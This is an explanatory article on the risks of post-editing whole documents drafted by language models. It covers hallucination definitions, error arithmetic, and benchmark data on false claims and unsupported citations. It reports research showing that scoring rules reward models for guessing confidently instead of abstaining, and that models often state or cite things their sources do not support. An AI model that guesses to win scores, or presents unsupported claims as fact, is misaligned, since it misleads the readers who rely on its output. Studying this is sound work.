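# The risks of letting a language model draft a whole document and editing it afterwards

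## What does it mean to let a model draft a whole document and then edit it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many people have used such models to write complete articles, reports and briefs, which they then correct before publication. Translators have worked this way with machine output since the 1950s. They call it post-editing, and researchers now also use the term for editing language models' drafts. The method is fast, and the draft usually reads well. Whether it is a sound way to produce a document that readers will rely on for facts depends on how many false statements the draft contains, how many of them the editor finds, and what effect the rest have after publication.

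### From prompt to publication

A person writes a prompt that gives the topic, the length and perhaps some notes or documents. The model returns a complete draft, often within minutes. The person reads it from top to bottom, changes whatever looks wrong, and then sends or publishes it.

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied a small version of this with 81 participants. Each participant listed a few details for a personal text such as wedding vows or an apology letter, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft, and the participant edited the draft for at least two minutes. Editing moved the texts towards each person's own style, but they stayed closer to the model's style than to what the same people wrote unaided. To study style alone, the researchers had participants supply the facts themselves, whereas someone editing a model's report on an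 unfamiliar subject doesn't already know the facts.

*Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship* (Cohen, 2026) describes one newer product that offers to "auto-draft" an entire academic paper and another that advertises 20 minutes from raw data to final text. Cohen also tried the method on a subject he did not know. He had Claude, Anthropic's model, read 232 state statutes and regulations on child care in the United States and asked for a table. Within minutes he had a full report, and after a few more prompts he had what he took for a decent review essay. His wife, who studies early childhood programs, then read it. She found that the figures were mostly correct, but the conclusions about trends were clumsy and too broad, and a good deal was missing about how child care sites depart from written policy. This is only one anecdote, but many editors are in Cohen's situation, where the draft looks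 fine to the person who has to correct it.

### What post-editing was, and what is missing now

*Introduction*, an overview of post-editing by Vieira, Alonso and Bywood, goes back to 1951, when the machine translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed a "mixed" process for texts that needed high accuracy. He asked which parts of it "should be given to the human partner". Some early researchers did not expect that partner to know the original language, because expert translators were scarce and someone who only had to tidy up the English would be easier to find.

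Editors of machine translations at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, could at least see the original text. *Research Methodology for Machine Translation* (Edmundson and Hays, 1958) describes how a computer printed a Russian scientific article as a list, with each Russian word in one column and its possible English equivalents in others. The editor marked the right equivalent or wrote in a better one, and the researchers used those marks to improve the program.

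In 1966 a committee reported in the National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation* that when a Georgetown University project resorted to post-editing in 1962, the result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. The edited text also still contained errors. Machine output was barely readable then, and one sample describes experiments on "maritime piglets" where the Russian text meant guinea pigs. Any editor would have noticed that mistake, but a wrong date in a modern model's fluent paragraph doesn't stand out.

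The current international standard (ISO, 2017) defines post-editing as editing and correcting machine translation output. It notes that the work involves three texts: the source, the machine's version and the final version. In September, the German standards body DIN (2026) published a draft revision that widens the title to "non-human translation output". DIN lists new annex sections on generative AI and large language models, but the subject is still translation, so there is still a source text.

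Kim and Kim (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, write the task as a function,

PE = P(S, T),

where S is the source document, T the draft translation and PE the corrected text. When a model writes an article from a prompt, S is gone. The editor has T, plus whatever he or she happens to know. Anything that could play the part of S lies scattered over books, databases and web pages, and somebody has to find it claim by claim. If the model worked from documents, or fetched some while writing (retrieval), those fill part of the gap, although they seldom line up with the draft sentence by sentence as an original does with its translation. The closest precedent is the old monolingual or "blind" post-editing. Even there an original existed, and a second person could consult it.

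### How the draft comes about

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. For a prompt q and a draft of n tokens, the probability of the whole draft is therefore a product:

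P(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose the model writes that a company was founded in 1987, when the right year is 1978. The wrong year is then part of the input, just as the prompt is, and a later sentence about the company's thirtieth anniversary will probably put it in 2017. Within one pass the model cannot go back and change the year, though it may correct itself further on.

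A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and many products search the web, then reread and revise their drafts. In each of these passes, the model still generates text one token at a time. According to the review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), the basic training optimises for text that is coherent and fits its context rather than for accuracy.

### What counts as an error

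A model's false statements are usually called hallucinations, but the meaning of the word has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the change. In machine translation, the word meant output unrelated to the source text. In summarization, it came to mean anything the source did not support, and it is now used loosely for any false output. In the paper's example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summarization might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

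Factuality is whether a statement is true, and faithfulness is whether the documents given to the model support it. Hallucination here means a fluent statement that is false or that those documents don't support.

A statement can be true but unsupported by its source, or faithful to a source that is wrong. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The year in the summary "Zac Goldsmith will stand in the 2016 London mayoral election" is correct but appears nowhere in the article, so the sentence is true but unsupported. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse case, in which an AI search engine credited the film *Kick* with bringing Sajid Nadiadwala "various debutant director awards". The sentence was faithful to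 a Wikipedia passage, but the passage was wrong, since he had won only one such award.

For an editor, it is more useful to count every unsupported sentence as an error, even a true one, because true and false unsupported sentences look the same on the page. Liu and colleagues use a less strict definition, under which a model hallucinates only if at least one of its claims is false by the chosen standard of truth, and a claim that nobody can settle stays "unknown". In the systems of 2020, which are long obsolete, Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the details with no basis in the source were wrong. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also counts it as unfaithful when a model contradicts its own earlier text, which a careful reader can catch without any outside source.

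A sentence is too large a unit for counting errors. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), which describes a checking system for companies, gives the example of a sentence reporting revenue of $4.2 billion and net income of $0.8 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025. Either figure could be wrong while the other is right, so the sentence holds two atomic claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) defines these as the smallest self-contained propositions that a person can evaluate independently against evidence. In 2023, Min and colleagues, who made the unit popular, counted an average of 4.4 atomic claims per ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Splitting a sentence into claims takes some care because "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true", as Liu and colleagues point out. An editor who cuts "likely" to tighten a sentence therefore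 changes what it asserts.

### Proofreading, editing and fact-checking

People use "editing" to describe three different jobs. Proofreading corrects spelling, grammar and punctuation. Editing in the strict sense works on structure, which means deciding what comes first, what the argument needs and what to cut. A person can do both using only the draft. Fact-checking compares each claim with a source outside the draft. A proofreader can therefore correct every language error on a page and still leave a wrong founding year in it.

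*DEER* (2025), a test of AI systems that write expert reports, gives an example of fact-checking in practice. Two people with a master's degree or equivalent experience in the subject separately judged whether the cited source explicitly supported each of 100 claims, then settled disagreements by discussion. A claim passed only if the source clearly and directly contained its core facts, such as figures, causes and definitions. Even this check tests only whether a claim is faithful to its citation, so the *Kick* sentence would pass.

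The work of checking a draft depends heavily on whether the checker knows where to look. Min and colleagues paid freelancers to check short biographies against Wikipedia, at about $4 for a text of some 35 claims. At that rate, 200 claims would have cost less than $25. *DeepFact* (2026) describes an attempt to verify research reports by AI agents against the scientific literature at large. One report could hold hundreds of verifiable statements, a single hard claim could take hours, and specialists working slightly outside their own field were slower and made more mistakes. The paper concludes that checking every claim this way is infeasible at scale. Someone who "reviewed" an AI draft may have done either kind of check, but is unlikely to have checked every claim in a long technical report against the literature.

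### The argument, with numbers

The case against letting a model draft a document and editing it afterwards depends on three claims: the draft contains errors, the editor misses some of them, and the remaining errors do harm. If any of these is false, the case fails. A model might become accurate enough that its errors hardly matter, or an editor might check every claim. Many documents, such as a memo to start a discussion, can contain a wrong detail without hurting anyone. People also make mistakes in drafts they write themselves, so this method should be compared with others that take the same effort.

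The second link is the least obvious, because the editor's job is to catch errors, but two studies give reason to doubt that editors will. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found that people who edited AI-written audio descriptions could miss subtle inaccuracies or hold on to the draft's wording. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and Lee, 2025) found that authors who did not know where an abstract came from made fewer edits to AI-written ones than to human-written ones, often because the AI text seemed more readable.

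An example with assumed numbers shows how the first two links combine. An article has 200 checkable claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. At the density of those 2023 biographies, 200 claims fill about 900 words. The expected number of errors is 200 × 0.02 = 4, and the chance that the draft contains none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. If an editor catches 60% of the errors and introduces no new ones, each claim is still wrong with probability 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. On average 1.6 errors remain, and the chance that none remain is 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 20%. Other catch rates give the following results.

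| Share of errors the editor catches | Errors left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 96% |

If a draft has n claims, each wrong with probability p, and the editor catches a fraction c of the errors, the chance that no errors remain is (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ. For a given n, this depends only on the product p(1 − c), so a better model can substitute for a better editor. In a draft with 200 claims, cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.5% while the editor still catches 60% of errors gives a 67% chance of an error-free text, the same as keeping the old model and raising the catch rate to 90%. This holds only if the editor stays equally alert when there are fewer errors to find, which is not a safe assumption.

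The example also assumes that errors are independent, which they often are not. Min and colleagues found claims that depended on earlier, unsupported claims in the same text. Suppose the 200 claims fall into 50 groups of four, and each group has a 2% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The expected number of errors is still 4, but the chance of a flawless draft rises from 1.8% to about 36%, and any flawed draft has at least four errors. The expected number of errors is therefore a more reliable estimate than the chance of a flawless draft, which depends heavily on how errors cluster.

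Counting also treats a misspelled middle name and a wrong dose as equal errors. The 200 claims don't include anything the draft leaves out, so an editor could have verified every figure in Cohen's child care report and still sent out a misleading account of American child care.

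## Why do language models state things that are false or unsupported?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation for false statements by language models. They argue that learning to imitate text makes some errors unavoidable at first, and that developers then fail to remove them because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

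Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding the answers they prefer.

### Writing valid text and recognising it

A base model will make errors even if its training text contains none, because a model that can't distinguish valid statements from invalid ones will sometimes write invalid ones.

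Kalai and colleagues make this precise with an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are random picks from the set of plausible errors. The model sorts the items by the probability it would give each one: anything above 1/|E| counts as valid and everything else as an error. The following bound then links its mistakes in writing to its mistakes in sorting:

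err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability that a text written by the model contains an error |
| err_IIV | The share of Is-It-Valid items that the model sorts wrongly |
| \|V\| | The number of plausible texts that are valid |
| \|E\| | The number of plausible texts that contain an error |
| δ | The difference between how often the texts that the model sorts as valid turn up in its own output and how often they turn up in the source of the training text |

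The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If the model accepts an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/\|E\|. The error made up only 1/(2\|E\|) of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appeared there. If the model instead rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the source, or 5% of the test, then 10% of its output, give or take δ, must be texts it rejects, valid or not. Each rejected text has a probability of 1/\|E\| or less, so the valid ones can make up at most \|V\|/\|E\| of the model's output. That share is very small, so almost all the rejected texts it produces must be errors.

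For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining keeps δ small too. If δ were large, the model could fit the training text better by scaling the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down together, and training would normally make that change. With both terms near zero, a base model that misclassifies 5% of the items will make errors in at least about 10% of what it writes.

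The bound treats a text as either right or wrong. If the text is a whole report, one false claim makes it an error, so err is the chance that the report contains at least one false claim, which was about 98% in the earlier example. It doesn't measure how many false claims the report contains.

### Facts that appear only once

A language model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but people's birthdays follow no such pattern. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

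If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reason is not that models forget what they have read only once. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one the sample doesn't contain. If many birthdays appear once, many others don't appear at all, and for those the model can only guess. In the simplified setting of the proof, where every answer is random and unrelated to the others, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

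err ≥ sr − 2/\|E\| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples and \|E\| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. With a billion examples and sr = 0.2, the two middle terms together subtract about one percentage point, so the error rate is at least about 19% minus δ. Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text doesn't remove this lower bound, because a base model gives such answers only about as often as they appear in that text.

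Models therefore rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they are much more likely to make mistakes about a date from a single obituary or a detail from the minutes of one town meeting. Specialised reports are full of such details. The theory explains invented references less well. Authors and publishers mention a publication in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models are known for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse place to store titles than a database. That weakness could shrink as models improve, unlike the minimum error rate for facts that appear only once.

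An experiment with small models supports the view that missing knowledge is an important cause of false statements. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, compared two models of 2.8 billion parameters that were trained on the same text but combine information from earlier words in different ways. Pythia uses attention, the mechanism in most current models, and Mamba doesn't. Each model answered 3 of 200 difficult factual questions correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182. With scores that low, the test could easily miss a small effect of design, but changing the design clearly didn't supply the missing facts.

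### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching a model to abstain. Most tests discourage this, because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave little.

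The 2025 paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the minimum confidence the examiner wants, and stating this rule in the question. If a guess has probability r of being right, its expected score is then r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if r is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2), and the expected score is r − 3(1 − r), or 4r − 3.

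| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 |

Results from two older OpenAI models show how much the scoring rule matters. On the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. But if a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and an abstention scored 0, o4-mini would average about −2.10 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.46. A model that always abstained would beat them both. Under instructions that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed at nearly everything and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's.

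In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four models then near the frontier (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even when the question stated the penalty, so they were guessing too often for those penalties.

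This shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the falsehood in a typical draft comes from it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy, so developers don't always put test scores first. Users may also reward guessing. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which many people preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. Changing the tests wouldn't change that preference, and Kalai and colleagues concede that real users seldom state how confident they want a model to be.

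### When the model has documents

A model that can look up a person's birthday doesn't have to remember it. But the search has to find the right page, the page has to be correct, and the model has to use it. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing conclusive, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing.

The search may return the wrong passage. Someone who asks for a company's 2025 revenue may get the 2024 annual report, whose figure looks just as suitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists several weak points in retrieval: the model's input can hold a limited amount of text, the ranking of passages is imperfect, and what the model writes may be only loosely connected to what the search found.

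Sadi and colleagues tested what happens when the supplied text is wrong. They took 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, and hid a false version (Sydney) among unrelated true statements. In texts of 31 lines, every attention model with at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood at least 94.6% of the time. Even on facts that both models of a matched pair otherwise got right, the attention models repeated it in 93.5% or more of cases. Mamba models did so less often, 76.3% of the time at the largest size. The models were very small by current standards, and they were partly following instructions, because the prompt included examples that asked for answers from the text only. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often a current product repeats a bad source, but it shows that a false statement in a document can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would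 otherwise get right. As with the *Kick* sentence, checking the answer against that document won't reveal the error.

Sources can also contradict each other or what the model learned in training. Sadi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models often followed the supplied text over their own knowledge, though the extent varied with the model and the evidence. Other work they cite found that irrelevant passages distract models and that a passage's position affects how well they use it. If one document gives a company's founding year as 1978 and another gives 1987, a draft that includes only one year contradicts one of the sources and doesn't show the reader that they disagree.

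Sometimes the genre calls for a detail that no document contains. A biography normally gives a date of birth, and a reference needs an author, a title and a year. Because pretraining rewards text that fits over text that is accurate, a model tends to fill such gaps. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, without web search. All three gave a plausible title and a year, and none got either right. DeepSeek's answer placed him at Harvard in 2005, but he finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. A model can also invent details when it has documents to work from, as with the election year in the Zac Goldsmith summary. When a model invents a date instead of leaving a blank, the editor can't tell from the draft that the date needs looking up.

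### Is hallucination inevitable?

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". One of their arguments uses a method called diagonalisation. They number all possible models and questions, then define the "true" answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. But because the "true" answers are defined to contradict the models, the proof doesn't show whether a real model will get a real founding year wrong. It also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, since that differs from the "true" answer too.

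Another argument starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. If a model answered yes or no for every program and was wrong about only finitely many, someone could solve the halting problem by storing the right answers to those exceptions in a table and using the model for the rest. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can solve it for every program. A model that always has to answer yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

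Mohsin and colleagues also point out that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. This proves that every model lacks some facts, but a missing fact leads to a false statement only if the model answers anyway.

Kalai and colleagues reply that errors are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a very simple system, a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it also imitates ordinary text very badly, so its δ is large and the bound doesn't apply. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, gives the same reply, that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

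Such a database could answer too few questions to be useful for writing reports. Imamura shows that, for a formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no computer program can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. A system that never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that have a settled answer. This is a worst-case result about formal logic, and Imamura states explicitly that it does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

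Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid errors if it didn't match the statistics of its training text. Building on a theory by Kalai and Vempala, they found that this alone doesn't help. Any model that makes statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, and more data alone doesn't prevent this. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for statements that can be inferred from the training data. For example, a model trained on text that gives a company's founding year as 1978 can infer that the company turned thirty in 2008, even if no one has ever written that sentence.

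So none of these theorems forces a model to put a false date in a report, because it can leave the date out. The harder problem is identifying which dates to leave out. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to do this, using Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, without web search. In one approach, they rewarded right answers, penalised wrong ones and gave zero for abstaining, which is the rule from Kalai and colleagues on a different scale. Twelve training runs produced no consistent gains, though each used only 504 questions.

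In their other approach, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge whether each answer was right. They compared this with a simpler filter based on the original model's own confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the filter let through answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Per 100 questions, the selector let through about 26 right answers and the filter about 16, with between four and five wrong answers each. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct, because the automatic grading accepted only listed wordings.

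Even with the selector, the system left more than two thirds of the questions unanswered. On NQ-Open, a second set of questions not used in training, the selector beat the filter but still scored worse than always abstaining. A report on a specialised subject is also likely to raise questions unlike those used to train the selector.

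## How often do today's models get facts and sources wrong?

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, deducts one point for each wrong answer, the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page.

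Since October 2026, Artificial Analysis has used version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 private questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods, specifies that models answer in their own words, without tools such as web search. The test therefore measures what a model retains from training and whether it indicates when it lacks an answer.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

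hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answers correctly and measures the share of the rest that it answers wrongly. A model that gets 98 of 100 questions right and the other two wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%.

At the start of November 2026, four leading models had the following results per 100 questions. Most of the figures for the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The counts of wrong and unanswered questions, Claude Opus 5.5's right answers and Claude Fable 5.1's rate are approximate because they were calculated from other published figures.

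| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same index score, but their drafts would be very different to edit. Fable 5.1 knew the most, but when it didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Argon was almost never wrong but fully answered only half the questions. At the end of October, Google had opened Carbon only to selected users. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50%. Two newer models have since taken the lead on the share of right answers, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 17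 November 2026).

### From a hallucination rate to false sentences

Suppose an article needs 200 facts. The model knows a share k of them and writes those correctly. Of the rest, it gets a share h wrong, where h is its hallucination rate, and leaves the others out. The share of false claims in the article is then

(1 − k)h / (k + (1 − k)h)

| Share of the facts that the model knows | False claims at a rate of 50% | False claims at a rate of 11% |
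|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 of 195 (2.6%) | 1.1 of 191 (0.6%) |
| 80% | 20 of 180 (11%) | 4.4 of 164 (2.7%) |
| 60% | 40 of 160 (25%) | 8.8 of 129 (6.8%) |

The same model can therefore write an article with 2.6% false claims on a familiar subject and one with 25% on an obscure subject. This calculation probably understates the errors, because it assumes that a model leaves out what it doesn't know as readily in an article as in a quiz. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluHard* that models abstained substantially more often on short questions than in long answers.

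### What has changed since November 2025

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of its test, reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first at launch, with a score only slightly above zero. By April 2026, a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko had Claude Opus 4.7 in second place with 26 points, and in October Gemini 4 Carbon reached 54.

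The questions changed in between, but that can't explain a rise of about 50 points, because the new questions lowered scores on average. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version, with a median drop of 0.6.

In November 2025, the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates more than three times as high, so roughly 80% or above. The rates of Google's best models have since fallen to 4% and 11%, mostly because the models abstain far more often when they lack an answer.

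This rate hardly changed between Anthropic's largest models, from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 50% for Opus 5.5. Claude 4.1 Opus scored just above zero, so with a rate of 48% it must have got about a third of the questions right and about a third wrong. Opus 5.5 gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. It makes roughly half as many errors because it can answer more of the questions correctly, although it is no more likely to decline when it can't.

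A new version can also do worse on one measure and better on another. Carbon has a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, Argon, but answers ten more questions in every hundred correctly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after one week. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54% and accuracy rose by 8 points. Because versions differ, a figure for "ChatGPT" or "Claude" is nearly useless without a version and a date.

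The strongest models still have more trouble recalling facts than reasoning. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very difficult questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly in October 2026, but 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively.

### Claims that come with a citation

People who write reports usually want sources, and many let the model search for them. HalluHard tests this use more directly. Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. Another language model asked a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation had three answers. They instructed the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim.

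To control costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects other than programming and sampled five claims from each answer. An automatic judge built on GPT-5-mini then searched for each cited source and read it, even if it was a PDF. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or if the source didn't support what the model wrote. For example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA and stated that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to the paper, the test's answers should not change over time.

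For programming, the percentage instead refers to whole answers, and the judge failed any answer that contained even one invented package, function or installation command. The models date from late 2025.

| Model | Law (% of claims) | Research (% of claims) | Medicine (% of claims) | Programming (% of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
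| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Fan and colleagues report an average failure rate of 30.2% for Opus 4.5 with search, the lowest of any model they tested. That average combines the share of claims that failed with the share of answers that failed, which is the measure used for programming. The two rates are so similar for this model that leaving out programming barely changes the average.

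Web search helps with some tasks and not others. Fan and colleagues present their results as evidence that search does not resolve hallucinations, which is reasonable given that about 30% of claims still failed with it. But in their tests, search also cut Opus 4.5's failures in medicine by about two thirds. It did not improve GPT-5.2's legal answers or Opus 4.5's programs. Search already works very well for short questions with one settled answer. Fan and colleagues cite a result of 95.1% for GPT-5 with search on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the questions are themselves faulty.

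On the research questions, search made bad references much less common, but many claims still lacked support from the source they cited. The share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. An editor who checked only that each reference was real would catch the problem in 7.0% of Opus 4.5's claims but miss another 22.6% that the cited source didn't support.

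Fan and colleagues suggest this happens because titles appear all over the web, while the details of a paper often appear only in its full text, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. The PDF problem is a limitation of the tools and could disappear quickly. The researchers expect more computing time and better reading of sources to reduce this kind of failure, but they are less hopeful about obscure facts.

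More reasoning gave mixed results. The failure rate among GPT-5.2's legal claims fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% with the most, though a middle setting did worse than a low one. Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed at about 45% at every setting, while the number of different references grew from 734 to 1,073. If the failure rate doesn't change, a longer answer with more references contains more errors.

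The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict on content 87.9% of the time. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Differences of two or three points in the table, such as the one for GPT-5.2 in law, therefore mean little. The students took around ten hours, or about five minutes a claim. At that pace, checking 200 claims would take almost 17 hours.

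### Long research reports

Research agents plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report with citations. The report can cite a work that doesn't exist, cite a real work that doesn't support the claim, or give no source for a claim. Few measurements cover all three errors together.

Invented references now seem to be the smallest part of the problem, at least when agents can look things up. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that almost every citation pointed to a real record, but 15.9% of those real citations did not support their claims. The paper's first count of invented references was more than ten times too high because the checking program treated temporary refusals by the database as missing papers. An editor who finds a dead link should therefore look for the work elsewhere before concluding that the model invented it.

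The 15.9% figure depends on a language model, GLM-5.1, that read only the title and abstract of each cited record. It may have rejected some claims that the full text supports, and it may have accepted others that the abstract seems to support but the full text qualifies. The figure also leaves out citations that only partly supported their claims.

Other tests give better and worse results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two of them. In DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI Deep Research and 94% by Claude with search. DRACO, from 2026, uses 100 tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, its two weakest areas. These scores are marks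 against a list of grading criteria, with penalties for serious faults, so 65% doesn't mean that 35% of the citations were wrong. The lower score also doesn't prove that agents got worse between the two tests.

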